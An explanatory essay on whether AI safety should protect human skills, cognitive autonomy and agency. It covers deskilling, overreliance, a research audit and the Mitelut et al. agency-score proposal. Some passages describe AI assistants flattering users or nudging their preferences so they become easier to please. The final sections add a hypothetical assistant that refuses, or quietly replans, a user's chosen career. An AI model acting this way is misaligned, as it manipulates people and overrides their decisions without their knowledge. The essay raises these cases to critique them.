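# Should AI Safety Include Protecting Human Intelligence and Agency?

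## Physical safety, human skill and human agency

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm. Most of its work concerns accidents, deliberate misuse, and the possibility of people losing control of very capable systems. Some researchers and policy groups want the field to also protect people's ability to think for themselves, to learn and keep skills, and to make their own decisions. An AI system could damage all of these abilities while working as its makers intended and without injuring anyone, so people disagree about whether "safety" is the right word.

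The question is a practical one because more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). In a US survey reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence guided by over 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists "risks to human autonomy" among the systemic risks, along with effects on jobs.

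### What engineers mean by safety

Safety engineers define safety fairly precisely. The standard definitions appear in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft product standards. It defines harm as injury or other damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and a tolerable (or acceptable) risk is one that people accept in a particular context, based on their society's current values.

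Under this definition, a safe product can still hurt people, as cars do every day. A car is safe enough to sell when its makers have reduced the risk to a level society accepts, and that level changes with technology and expectations. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, stress that there is no universal standard for acceptable risk. What counts as acceptable varies by industry and application, and always involves a value judgement.

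Engineers have traditionally looked for a narrower set of harms than the idea of risk covers. These are direct and mostly physical, such as death, burns and broken bones, along with severe psychological injury. Mental overload is the one aspect of thinking that safety researchers study closely. A crowded cockpit display, for example, can overload a pilot, who then reacts too late. Fearnley and Habli also describe how writers on AI have extended "safety" well beyond these concerns, which some specialists resist.

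### Autonomy and what it rests on

The vocabulary for the human side is less settled. Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as self-rule, which people have when they can choose goals that fit their own values and act accordingly. They divide autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are their own, not the result of manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. Both depend on competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-regulation.

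A woman choosing a pension fund has authenticity if her preference for low risk is her own and no salesman planted it, and agency if she can move her money. Both are at risk if she lacks competence, because she cannot tell whether the fund she picks does what she wants or whether the argument that persuaded her was any good.

Cognitive autonomy, a narrower term, is a person's ability to form beliefs, preferences and judgements by their own reasoning, without manipulation or unexamined deference. A person can have cognitive autonomy with little agency, or the reverse. A prisoner may reason freely but be able to do very little, while someone with every option open may adopt all their opinions from a chatbot without examining them.

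There is no consensus definition of autonomy for people working with AI, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, so changes in it are hard to measure and cannot yet be recorded the way injuries can. Under this scheme, losing a skill also does not always reduce autonomy. A skill matters to autonomy when a person needs it to judge or act for themselves, and most adults who have forgotten long division manage their lives just as well without it.

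### The terms for reliance and skill

Cognitive offloading means using an external tool, such as a shopping list or a calculator, to reduce the mental work a task demands. This is often sensible because it frees attention for other things. The worry is what happens to a skill that someone offloads for years.

Deskilling is the gradual loss of a skill through lack of practice. A person may also never learn a skill because a tool did the work during the learning period. In *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) call this "never-skilling" and add a further category, "mis-skilling", in which a learner picks up a flawed competence that looks like real learning. They cite a second-year resident who struggled to explain the reasoning behind an AI-generated clinical note that was flawless in structure and detail.

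The difference between deskilling and never learning matters in practice. An experienced doctor who has grown rusty knows what a careful reading involves and can go back to practising, but a trainee who never learned doesn't know this and may not suspect that anything is missing. Asking trainees to assess themselves is unlikely to help much. Tsim and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment with simulated patients in which at least 95% of the 157 first-year medical students overestimated their own performance.

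Overreliance is harder to define. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the usual definition, which is accepting incorrect output, or delegating a decision to an AI system when that is inappropriate, as when a doctor accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that overreliance is a behaviour, usually unintended, and is distinct from trust. For example, a tired doctor can distrust a tool and still keep accepting its output.

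Researchers have tried to measure overreliance. By one criterion in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a paper on decision support in industry, reliance may be excessive when people accept suggestions more often than the system is right. By another, it may be excessive when they accept wrong suggestions more readily than correct ones. Suppose a tool is right 90 times in 100 and a doctor, whose own readings are less accurate, accepts all 100 suggestions. By the first criterion, her reliance may be excessive. But if she can't tell which ten are wrong, overruling ten at random would produce more errors, so accepting them all is reasonable if only accuracy matters. A fuller definition of overreliance is therefore depending on an AI system more than its accuracy justifies, or more than one's own need to stay competent justifies, and most of the controversy is about that need.

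Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when it is wrong. In aviation, it has led people to miss problems that an automated system failed to flag and to act on bad advice from the system. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work.

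Automation bias, overreliance and deskilling may be stages of one process. Automation bias is a tendency, overreliance is the behaviour it can produce, and deskilling may follow months of that behaviour. The process can also reinforce itself, because a person with less skill is less able to scrutinise the next answer.

### Four problems that people run together

Complaints that AI harms human thinking usually mix four problems: losing a skill, forming distorted beliefs, becoming dependent on a product, and losing control over decisions. Each can occur without the others.

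A driver who has used satellite navigation for ten years may no longer be able to read a map. She has lost only a skill, because she still knows where she is, does not crave the device and chooses her own destination.

People can develop distorted beliefs even when their skills are intact. Chatbots often tell users what fits their stated preferences rather than what is accurate, which researchers call sycophancy. They can also influence users in subtler ways than flattery. In one study that Bengio and colleagues report, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards those the model suggested. In their scheme, this damages authenticity as well as competence.

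Dependence concerns how a person copes without AI. It may be emotional. OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of the people who used it in a given week. Dependence may also be practical, as when an office has no other way left to do a job. *Brainrot* (2026) lists both deskilling and addiction in its title as overlooked AI risks. The two are distinct, because a person can be addicted to a product without losing any skill.

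People can also lose control over decisions without losing any skill. A man whose bank refuses him a loan because of a scoring system may understand finance very well and never have used a chatbot, but he has no say in the decision. The same could happen to a whole society if officials and firms hand over so many judgements to such systems that nobody can effectively question them. Some researchers argue that weaker decision-making skills would leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, and that many small losses could add up across economic and political systems until they cross some threshold. Bengio and colleagues call these possibilities "highly speculative" and note that methods for measuring them are lacking. The United Nations panel similarly finds that existing evidence covers single points in time and doesn't show how effects accumulate.

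In AI safety, "loss of control" normally refers to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. This section concerns how people can also lose control by handing decisions to AI one at a time, each for a decent reason, even when the AI follows instructions.

| Problem | How to detect it | A remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill | Test people with the tool switched off | Regular practice without the tool |
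| Distorted belief | Compare what people believe, before and after use, with the evidence | More accurate and less flattering answers |
| Dependence | Watch what happens when people try to stop or switch | Limits on compulsive design; a working alternative |
| Loss of control over decisions | Find out who can question or reverse a decision | Rights of appeal; overseers with the power to overrule |

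Fixing one problem can make another worse. A more accurate chatbot gives its users fewer false beliefs, but its accuracy also gives them less reason to practise their own skills.

### A clinic that passes every test

An invented example combines the engineering and human definitions. A clinic reads 10,000 scans a year, of which 100 show cancer. Without AI, its doctors find 85 of these. The clinic then buys an AI system that marks suspicious areas, and the doctors find 95 with its help.

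The clinic's safety team follows the procedure that ISO/IEC recommend. It identifies the users, the patients, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, then lists the hazards, estimates the risk of each, and reduces any that are not tolerable. It counts missed cancers, false alarms and software crashes. The tool passes every check for five years. By then, the doctors would find only 70 of every 100 cancers if they read without the tool, but nobody knows this because nobody has tested them that way.

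The team was careful, but the decline is hard to detect. It is slow, so each monthly audit looks like the one before. No single output is faulty, so the incident log is empty. The doctors use the tool willingly and the patients are better off, so there are no complaints to investigate. Most importantly, the loss shows only when the doctors work without the tool, and every test is done with it on. The United Nations panel recommends evaluating the whole deployed system, including its users, rather than the model alone. This is good advice, but here it would still produce the figure of 95. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) makes the necessary distinction that the human and the AI system together may be more capable than before while the human alone is less capable, though the field evidence for the decline in unaided ability is thin and contested.

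If the team did find out, it could treat the lost skill as a hazard, since ISO/IEC tell designers to plan for readily predictable human behaviour, and growing reliance on a good tool is surely predictable. If the tool is out of service two days a year, the doctors read about 80 scans a year without it, and their lost skill leads to one extra missed cancer roughly every eight years. The tool finds ten extra cancers every year. Even a three-month breakdown would lead to only about four extra missed cancers. On these figures the clinic is far safer than it was before the tool, and a sensible engineer would change nothing.

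An unnoticed fault can outweigh the tool's benefit. Suppose the clinic replaces its scanners, and the tool finds only 60 in 100 cancers on the new images. Five years ago, the doctors would have spotted tumours the tool had missed and reported the problem. Doctors who now pass on whatever the tool marks might not notice for six months. In that time they would find 30 of 50 cancers, whereas five years ago they would have found 42 or 43 working alone. The difference is about a dozen missed cancers, more than the number of extra cancers the tool normally helps them find in a year. Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong.

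The engineering definition therefore has room for the doctors' skill, as a backup that can decline without anyone noticing. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes how more reliable systems erode the abilities people need when those systems fail. Practising to maintain those abilities can also put patients at risk. If the clinic's doctors still had their old skill and read scans without the tool one day a week, they would miss about two cancers a year that the tool would have caught, unless the tool checked the scans afterwards.

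A backup also matters only while nothing better can replace it. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) covers a health conference where the hospital executive Eric Poon said that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Nabil Chehade, a surgeon, recalled that older surgeons once had a similar fear, that colleagues who trained on keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Over 15 or 20 years, he said, the technology improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening the patient up. If scan-reading goes the same way, a second AI system might one day catch the first one's faults better than any doctor, and the safety team could stop protecting doctors' skill as a backup.

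People disagree about whether anything would still be missing at that point. The doctors would have lost the ability to form their own view of a scan, and their patients could no longer get an informed second opinion from a person. Neither loss is an injury to health, property or the environment. One question is whether such a loss is a safety matter in its own right, only when somebody may be hurt because of it, or not at all. A second is what policy should do about it. Governments can take up the second question without settling the first, because they can protect a skill through medical training rules, schools or employment law without calling its loss a failure of safety.

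## The case for treating damage to human thinking as a safety problem

People who want AI safety to cover losses like these seldom set out their reasoning in full. Put together from several writers, it goes like this:

1. Using AI can damage mental capacities that people need.
2. Developers can foresee the damage, and their design choices affect how much of it occurs.
3. Users cannot easily see the damage or prevent it on their own.
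4. AI safety exists to deal with harms that developers can foresee and reduce and that users cannot easily avoid.
5. AI safety should therefore deal with this one.

The claims about damage, foresight and what users can see are mostly empirical, so evidence could refute them. For example, the argument would fail if people who had used AI for years did as well without it as people who had never used it. The word "need" involves a moral judgement, because no experiment can establish which capacities people ought to keep. The claim about what AI safety is for is also partly moral, because it concerns what the field should do as well as what it has done so far.

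### Which capacities people need

In *Brainrot*, Ilias Chalkidis and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen review the evidence of harm and conclude that heavy reliance on AI raises the risk of cognitive decline. They also warn that most of the studies are one-time surveys that rely on people's descriptions of themselves, and that many cover unusual groups such as endoscopists or management consultants. The evidence shows that AI can damage skills, but it is much less certain how often and how badly, which a safety team would want to know when deciding what to work on.

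People can also lose some skills without much harm. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a philosophy paper, starts from the intuition that there is nothing wrong with using a robot vacuum cleaner or a pocket calculator, but something wrong with asking a language model which candidate to date, or having it write one's first academic essay. It proposes that people avoid losing "fundamental skills", an idea it draws from debates about the aims of education. The word "first" matters because a professor who has written fifty essays loses little by handing over the next one. What a person needs to practise therefore depends on how much they have already learned.

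People value their mental capacities partly because these help them catch errors, as the clinic's doctors once did, and take part in self-government. The think tank Centre for Future Generations argues in *Cognitive integrity is the next frontier in AI governance* that political participation depends on independent judgement and critical reasoning, and that human oversight of AI means little unless people can still think for themselves.

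People also earn a living from their skills, and Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* warns that AI may lower the value of individual expertise. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) describes one way this can happen, in which machines make employers less dependent on specialised workers and so give employers more control. But lost earnings are a weaker reason for AI safety to get involved, because people can lose earnings without any damage to their thinking. A translator may be as good as ever and still earn less once clients accept a machine's draft.

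Many people also value these capacities for their own sake. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) separates the practical worry about deskilled doctors, which depends on how often the AI fails and how urgent the procedure is, from the idea that exercising certain skills is part of a good human life. The philosopher Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, argues that standing on the summit of Mount Everest is an achievement for someone who climbed there, but not for someone who came by helicopter. Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects on similar grounds to OpenAI defining artificial general intelligence by "economically valuable work", because this leaves out everything people do with their minds that has no market price.

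As machines improve, one of these reasons could weaken while the other remains. A reliable enough machine could make the clinic doctors' skill unnecessary as a backup. But if thinking for oneself is part of living well, a better machine doesn't help, and may make things worse because the thinking becomes easier to skip. Which reason matters more surely depends on the activity. Most patients care more about getting a correct diagnosis than about whether their doctor flourishes, but few people would want even an excellent machine to decide whom they marry.

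### Damage that developers can foresee

This worry is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates cautions that writing will weaken people's memories. Engineers, including those who now build AI assistants, have had a more useful warning since 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation". As Ferdman recounts, Bainbridge pointed out that people can quickly recall the knowledge they need for a task only if they use it often, so an operator who handles only the exceptions is badly prepared for them.

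Commercial pressure makes skill loss easier to predict. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), which treats the loss of human autonomy as a threat to humanity's existence, describes a cycle in which firms adopt a technology because it is efficient, their workers lose skills, and the firms come to rely on the technology even more. But *Labor, Capital, and Machine* notes that the link between technology and deskilling is neither linear nor deterministic, a point critics have long made against the theory that automation steadily strips workers of skill. The argument requires only that skill loss be foreseeable enough for a competent designer to list it among the things that could go wrong.

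Whether AI damages people's thinking depends partly on the product. *Position* (2026) treats external aids as a normal part of human intelligence, and argues that the danger lies in "unstructured delegation", where people hand over evaluation and judgement without taking up any new role. The same model could write a student's essay on request, or ask for a draft first and then criticise it. Chalkidis and Søgaard found in three toy examples that a single paragraph of instructions was enough to make a chatbot ask the user questions before answering, but they did not test whether users learned more.

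### Why careful users may not be able to protect themselves

Tsim and colleagues say deskilling is the most visible of the failures they describe in medical training, because a doctor who once passed an assessment will do worse on the next. This is a fair objection to the claim that the damage is hidden, but it holds only where somebody tests people without the AI, which the invented clinic never did. Hardly anyone is regularly tested on planning their life or weighing an argument, so a decline in those skills could go unnoticed.

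Companies may not notice either. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes product teams that use AI to generate ideas, screen them and test them on simulated customers. Such a team can appear to be doing well while it drifts away from what real customers want, because it can check its work only against other AI output. The lack of judgement may stay hidden until a new kind of problem arises that nobody in the organisation has learned to handle.

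The usual advice is to use AI tools more thoughtfully and actively. *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?*, a Wharton guide for managers, argues that the concern is how people use the technology, not the technology itself. It cites a study in which people who learned about a subject from ChatGPT wrote less persuasive advice than people who had used Google search, even when both groups had seen the same facts.

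Ferdman thinks this asks too much of individuals because of how people acquire abilities. Ferdman distinguishes skills from capacities. Skills are particular kinds of expertise, like basket-weaving or coding, and losing one may do no harm because it frees time for others. Capacities are the more general abilities to know and reason, to form moral and caring relationships, to create, and to exert the will when something is difficult. The will supports all the others because developing any capacity is hard work.

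People develop capacities through long practice, making mistakes, adjusting and gradually gaining control. They also depend on other people, such as mentors who show them how to do something and, just as importantly, why it is worth doing well. People who only ever reason shallowly never come to value better reasoning, so they have little motive to improve. When enough people reason this way, novices find fewer mentors and less respect for good reasoning, and the capacity for it may waste away across a whole society.

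Surroundings therefore matter in this account, because they invite some activities more than others, as a library invites reading and a phone invites scrolling. Ferdman calls an environment "capacity-hostile" when it offers few invitations to use a capacity and also discourages people from making up for the loss elsewhere. A washing machine is fine by this standard, because it only removes drudgery. Ferdman worries mainly about the cumulative effect of automating many activities at once. The chief example is an AI personal assistant that organises a user's day, advises on quarrels with friends and suggests a career. Its user may go from making plans to following them. Ferdman accepts that help with a daily schedule is harmless in itself and that users could ask an assistant to make them less dependent on it, but thinks only "virtuous superheroes", a phrase taken from the philosopher Carl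 Mitcham, are likely to do so.

A hypothetical law firm shows how this might work. A trainee who wants to learn drafts her contracts unaided and takes four hours on each, while the other trainees use AI and take one hour. After a month she has done a quarter as much work as each of them, and the partner who used to correct first drafts by hand has stopped because the AI drafts rarely need it. She knows exactly what she is losing and has the willpower to keep going, but she no longer has a teacher and may soon be out of a job.

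Ferdman's argument is philosophical and includes no measurement of how hostile any real workplace is. The emphasis on being physically present with other people is its least convincing part, since plenty of people have learned to reason from books and letters. The point about surroundings doesn't depend on that emphasis. It also doesn't depend on the belief that developing one's capacities is what makes a life go well, because a trainee who cares only about her salary is under the same pressure as one who loves the law.

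The structural view does complicate the case for treating damage to human thinking as an AI safety problem. If employers, schools and families do much to build or weaken people's capacities, a developer's safety team controls only some of the causes. For example, the team can change how an assistant responds to the trainee, but it can't make the partner read her drafts.

### An audit of what the field studies

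If AI safety exists to deal with harms like this, we would expect to find some work on them. Chalkidis and Søgaard looked for it in technical reports, system cards (documents in which a developer describes a model and how it was tested) and similar material for seven series of models from 2022 to 2025: DeepSeek, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and xAI's Grok. They searched the text for keywords on topics ranging from hate speech to addiction, then read the matching passages to check that each word was used in the relevant sense. They counted a topic even if the developer only discussed it.

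Discrimination and hate speech were concerns from the beginning. Cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear threats received more attention in the last two years of the period. Deskilling and addiction received very little attention.

The two researchers then searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which cover machine learning, and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The number of papers on AI safety grew from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025. But of roughly 18,000 papers on all subjects in 2025, only 10 dealt with threats to users' cognition or mental health. They found none on deskilling and two on addiction, one of which was about teaching software to suggest breaks. They saw similar trends at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability that is more open to critical work.

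Keyword counts are imprecise. The published list has only three terms for deskilling ("offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation"), so a paper showing that students learn less with a chatbot would go uncounted if its abstract mentioned only "learning outcomes". For the conference papers, the researchers used narrower terms to avoid false matches, which makes misses more likely, and there were too many papers to check by hand. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where much of this research appears, including a survey they cite on critical thinking among more than 300 knowledge workers. A company's public documents also may not reflect everything it studies. Chalkidis and Søgaard accept that a full picture would need a formal audit, and present their figures as a guide to general trends.

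The general finding probably still holds. Even if the search missed nine out of every ten relevant papers, the true number for 2025 would be about 100, or around one in twenty safety papers. Doctors, psychologists and education researchers plainly study the problem, so the gap is in safety research, among the people who build and align the models and are also the ones able to change them.

### Five explanations for the gap

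Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five explanations, which they say are based heavily on their own perception. The most straightforward is that companies must obey laws on discrimination and illegal content, while hardly any law deals with deskilling. Companies also have a commercial incentive to fix chatbots that insult customers or make things up, because customers stop using them. But a chatbot that makes its users do more of the work, or tells them to log off, is likely to lose traffic.

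Two further explanations concern how easy a harm is to study. A slur or a bomb recipe is visible in the text, whereas a person's slow loss of ability is not. Researchers are also under pressure to publish, so they choose easier problems such as toxic language, for which they already have datasets and benchmarks. To study skill loss, they would have to follow people across many conversations rather than label single replies.

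The last explanation is that university researchers tend to follow industry's agenda because companies have the money, the computers and much of the talent. This may be true of machine learning, but it can't be true of academia as a whole, because a lot of work on deskilling comes from medicine and other fields.

Nobody has tested these explanations against one another. A change at OpenAI in 2025 offers a partial test, because the company began checking for one of the neglected harms but not the other.

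### What developers test for now

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that the company was adding "emotional reliance" and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests. Its earlier tests in this area had focused on suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the emotional reliance test uses another AI model to check whether the tested model's replies break company policy on unhealthy emotional dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. The audit missed this change because the most recent OpenAI document it covered was the original GPT-5 system card of August 2025.

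Commercial incentives alone would not explain the change, since emotionally attached users are presumably loyal customers. Tangibility is a better explanation, because a grader can judge from one reply whether it encourages a lonely person to depend on the chatbot, but can't tell from a flawless essay whether the student who asked for it has stopped learning to write. Public pressure probably also played a part. CFG notes that the US Congress has heard from parents whose teenage children died by suicide after months of talking to chatbots, and there has been no comparable testimony about deskilling.

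Developers had gone a little further by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age, and it reports a separate emotional reliance test for users under 18. The card opens with a seven-point safety overview that covers matters such as cyberattacks, alignment and monitoring, but not users' skills. Its discussion of teenagers mentions skills as something AI can help them build.

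Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models is similar. Its contents list has headings for suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, child safety, political bias and misleading users, which cover some of the ways a chatbot could distort beliefs. About 27 of its roughly 210 pages assess the welfare of the model itself, but no heading in the contents list covers the effects on users' skills or reasoning. Anthropic may still train its models with these effects in mind.

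Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they watch for and the safeguards these would trigger. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) compared the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They cover misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, as well as models that escape human oversight or pursue their own goals. In its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI applied the categories of cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. In all these categories, the threat to oversight comes from the model. Oversight would also weaken if supervisors could no longer recognise a bad answer, but Singhal doesn't list that risk.

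Singhal argues that these frameworks provide security more than safety. They keep a model within limits set by its developer, whereas engineers judge the safety of the whole system, including its users. If this is right, a developer that ignores how its product affects users' abilities has not shown that the product is safe, however well the model behaves. The argument is strong in the case of doctors and pilots, whose loss of skill may injure someone.

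This argument is harder to extend to everyone else. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance show that a company can widen its idea of safety, but they concern mental health, which the engineers' definition of harm already covers. A man who can no longer plan his own week without an AI assistant is not ill, and he may never hurt anybody. Calling his loss a safety problem assumes that losing the ability to run one's own life is a harm in itself, and that AI safety should protect people from it. Evidence about skills can show how many people are in his position, but it can't settle whether either assumption is true.

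## Why an AI that does what people want may still reduce their control

The man who can no longer plan his own week may have an assistant that does exactly what he asks. A common standard in AI safety is intent alignment, which means making an AI system do what the people it serves intend. Researchers who work towards it worry about systems that misread instructions or pursue their own goals. His assistant does neither, so by this standard nothing has gone wrong.

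Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this standard is not enough. They are mainly concerned about future systems far more capable than people, though they see early signs in social media feeds. A system that tries to satisfy people can get better at supplying what they want, or it can shift their wants towards things that are easier to supply. Users end up satisfied either way, but in the second case they have lost some control over their lives.

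### Where intentions come from

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate this with two diagrams whose arrows show what influences what. The first shows how they think most safety researchers see the problem. A person judges what is good or safe, the AI's goals have to match that judgement, and safeguards prevent deliberate misuse. No arrow points to the person's judgement, so nothing in the diagram can change it. In the second diagram, the person's judgement still shapes the AI, but biology, society and the AI also shape that judgement.

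If the loops are real, people's approval of an AI's behaviour is a poor test of its safety, because the AI has helped to form their opinion.

The contrast is overstated, since hardly anyone in the field thinks people are immune to influence, and Mitelut and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers study deception and manipulation. Their more distinctive claim is that an AI can change what people want without lying or applying pressure, by repeatedly giving helpful advice.

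The three researchers doubt that people would notice they had less control. Their doubt is based on the "sense of agency", the feeling of being in control of one's actions. According to a leading theory, the brain predicts the result of a movement, and the feeling arises when the prediction matches what happens. From this feeling, a woman can tell whether she raised her own arm or somebody lifted it, but not where she got the idea of raising it. The man with the assistant approves every plan before he follows it, so he probably feels in charge of his week.

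### A user with four ways to spend Saturday

An invented example shows how the narrowing could happen. Every Saturday, Nadia asks an assistant how to spend the afternoon. She enjoys films, choir, painting and climbing. Each Saturday there is a 28% chance that she most wants to see a film, and a 24% chance for each of the others. The assistant recommends whatever she is most likely to want, so it recommends a film. It is honest and aims only to please her.

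Suppose each recommendation makes her slightly keener on films. The chance that she wants a film rises by one percentage point a week, and the chance that she wants each of the other three options falls by a third of a point. The last column of the table shows her effective number of options, which is one divided by the sum of the squared chances. It is four when she is equally likely to want each of the four and one when she always wants the same one.

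| Weeks of advice | Chance she wants a film | Chance she wants each other pastime | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 24% | 4.0 |
| 24 | 52% | 16% | 2.9 |
| 48 | 76% | 8% | 1.7 |
| 72 | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |

The assistant's advice matches her wishes 28% of the time at first and all of the time after 72 weeks, although it has learned nothing about her. A developer who tracked only user satisfaction would think the product kept improving.

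Nadia's tastes changed because of the assistant's advice. If choir had started at 28% instead, the same assistant would have had her singing every Saturday. Tastes can change for good reasons too, and nobody would object if she had simply discovered that she loved cinema. This example assumes that each recommendation makes her a little keener on the activity, and only evidence about real people can show whether that is true.

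### Scoring agency separately from approval

Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems should measure what happens to people's options and count it separately from what people approve of. They define agency by looking ahead. A person has it to the extent that she will have several worthwhile goals to choose from and the means to achieve the one she picks. Each goal *g* has a value *f(g)*, which reflects both how much it would contribute to her long-term well-being and whether she could achieve it. Her total agency *F* is the sum:

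F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₖ)

To judge an action, the system predicts each goal's value afterwards and adds them up again. A plain total can hide a loss, however. If Nadia's percentages stand for the values of her four pastimes, films gain exactly what the others lose, and the total stays at 100 throughout. The formula therefore includes a penalty:

K′ = U₁ × f(g₁) + U₂ × f(g₂) + … + Uₖ × f(gₖ)

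Here the values are those after the action. *U* is 1 if a goal has kept or gained value, and equals a penalty factor, ζ (zeta), if it has lost value. With ζ set at 0.5, the first film recommendation scores 64.5, which is 29 for films plus half of 71 for the rest. Saying nothing scores 100. Another version, Kʷ, adds up the same quantity for everyone the action affects.

An ordinary intent-aligned system picks the action that it expects a person to rate most highly, given what she intends. An agency-preserving system would pick the action for which that expected rating plus Kʷ is highest. Nadia's assistant would have to expect a very large gain in her rating to make up for a loss of 35.5 points, so it would probably list all four pastimes.

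Mitelut and colleagues think that relying on people to mark down advice that narrows their options "passes the buck" to users, who may not notice the effect and will find it harder to judge advice as AI systems become more capable. They also suspect that such systems will come to favour predictable people, because working out how an action will affect many complicated lives takes a great deal of computing.

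Nadia's case reveals flaws in the formula. The penalty applies to a goal's whole value however small the drop, so when painting slips from 24 to 23.67, the formula counts it as if it had lost half its value. When a goal disappears, its value is zero, and multiplying zero by a penalty still gives zero. In week 72, when the last traces of choir, painting and climbing vanish, the score is 100 whether or not the assistant recommends a film. The researchers also want to allow for penalties that no economic gain could outweigh. That would require a large negative ζ, and the formula would then rate weakening a goal as worse than destroying it.

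A penalty that grew with the size of the loss would avoid these problems. The researchers describe their equations as a high-level framework, and a developer could not use them as they stand.

### Small nudges in a simulation

In the simplest of three computer simulations that accompany the argument, a learning program observes a simulated person choose at random between four gambles 10,000 times. One pays 1 every time, another pays 4 a quarter of the time, another pays 10 a tenth of the time, and the last pays 100 once in a hundred tries. All four pay 1 on average, so a good adviser should not favour any of them. But the program updates its estimates after every result, so lucky streaks shift its rankings. It ranked the four gambles best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, respectively. Even a truthful adviser with accurate information can develop arbitrary preferences.

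The next simulation starts without an adviser. The value the person places on each of four options drifts at random, and after 10,000 steps the person has chosen all four about equally often. The researchers then add an adviser that recommends the option it thinks the person values most. Each recommendation also makes the person value that option more, but this effect is only 1/200 as large as the random influence. By the end, one option has crowded out the others.

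Such a weak influence prevails because random pushes mostly cancel out. After 10,000 random pushes of equal size, a value has typically moved only about 100 pushes from where it started, since 100 is the square root of 10,000. If 10,000 nudges, each one two-hundredth the size of a push, all go the same way, they add up to 50 pushes. The adviser also favours whichever option has already drifted ahead, so its nudges add to the random drift.

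The options narrowed more slowly when the adviser knew only the person's original tastes and could not update them. The options remained available when the researchers put a hard limit on how far the adviser could shift a value, a result they call trivial.

The simulated person collected more reward with the adviser than without, so a critic could say that this person was better off. Mitelut and colleagues would answer that the adviser changed the values used to measure that reward, which is what worries them.

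A more serious weakness is that the adviser never learns that narrowing people's wants makes them easier to please. The researchers built the nudge into the simulations, and a newspaper column or a persistent friend with the same steady influence would have the same effect. The simulations show what happens if advice consistently shifts values in one direction, but they don't support the claim that capable AI systems are bound to learn to change people because it is the easiest way to satisfy them.

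### Cost, progress and who gets the last word

Mitelut and colleagues answer several objections, including that no computer could work out how every action affects everyone's future options. They agree that a perfect calculation may be impossible, but insist that AI systems must do some version of it. They suggest starting with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a checklist, so that a system would check whether an action threatens somebody's liberty or freedom of opinion. A checklist is more workable, but it would not help Nadia, whose rights are intact.

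Another objection is that such checks would slow AI down and rule out useful applications. The researchers accept this and have no solution, except to say that people constantly consider how their actions affect others and still get things done. The restrictions could be severe, because most useful actions take an option away from somebody, as when a new bakery draws customers from an old one. A score that heavily penalised every such loss would prevent many ordinary activities.

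They also consider whether there are some needs that no adviser could influence. They say hunger is probably one, but that an AI could satisfy people's basic needs while those people lost control of everything else. They call this "domestication".

The deepest objection they discuss is that real agency may not matter much. People already give up freedoms to live safely among others, much as single cells did when they formed larger organisms. The researchers respond by asking who would have the right to make this choice for all of humanity, and whether it could ever be safe to hand nearly all control to a technology with no known limits. Both questions are good reasons for caution, but they wouldn't persuade somebody who had thought it over and would rather be looked after.

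A stronger objection, from outside the paper, is that a separate agency score gives a machine grounds to overrule what people ask for. Suppose Nadia decides to become a professional singer and asks the assistant to plan two years of full-time training. Painting and climbing will lose most of their value to her, so her plan counts as damage under the score. If the penalty for that damage were high enough, the assistant would refuse or quietly plan something more balanced. People close off options whenever they marry, take a vow or commit to a career, and the freedom to do so is a large part of what most of them mean by control.

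The proposal makes this worse in two ways. It counts only goals that promote well-being, so something has to decide which goals qualify. The researchers also say AI systems, not people, must increasingly do the evaluating, because people cannot foresee the effects.

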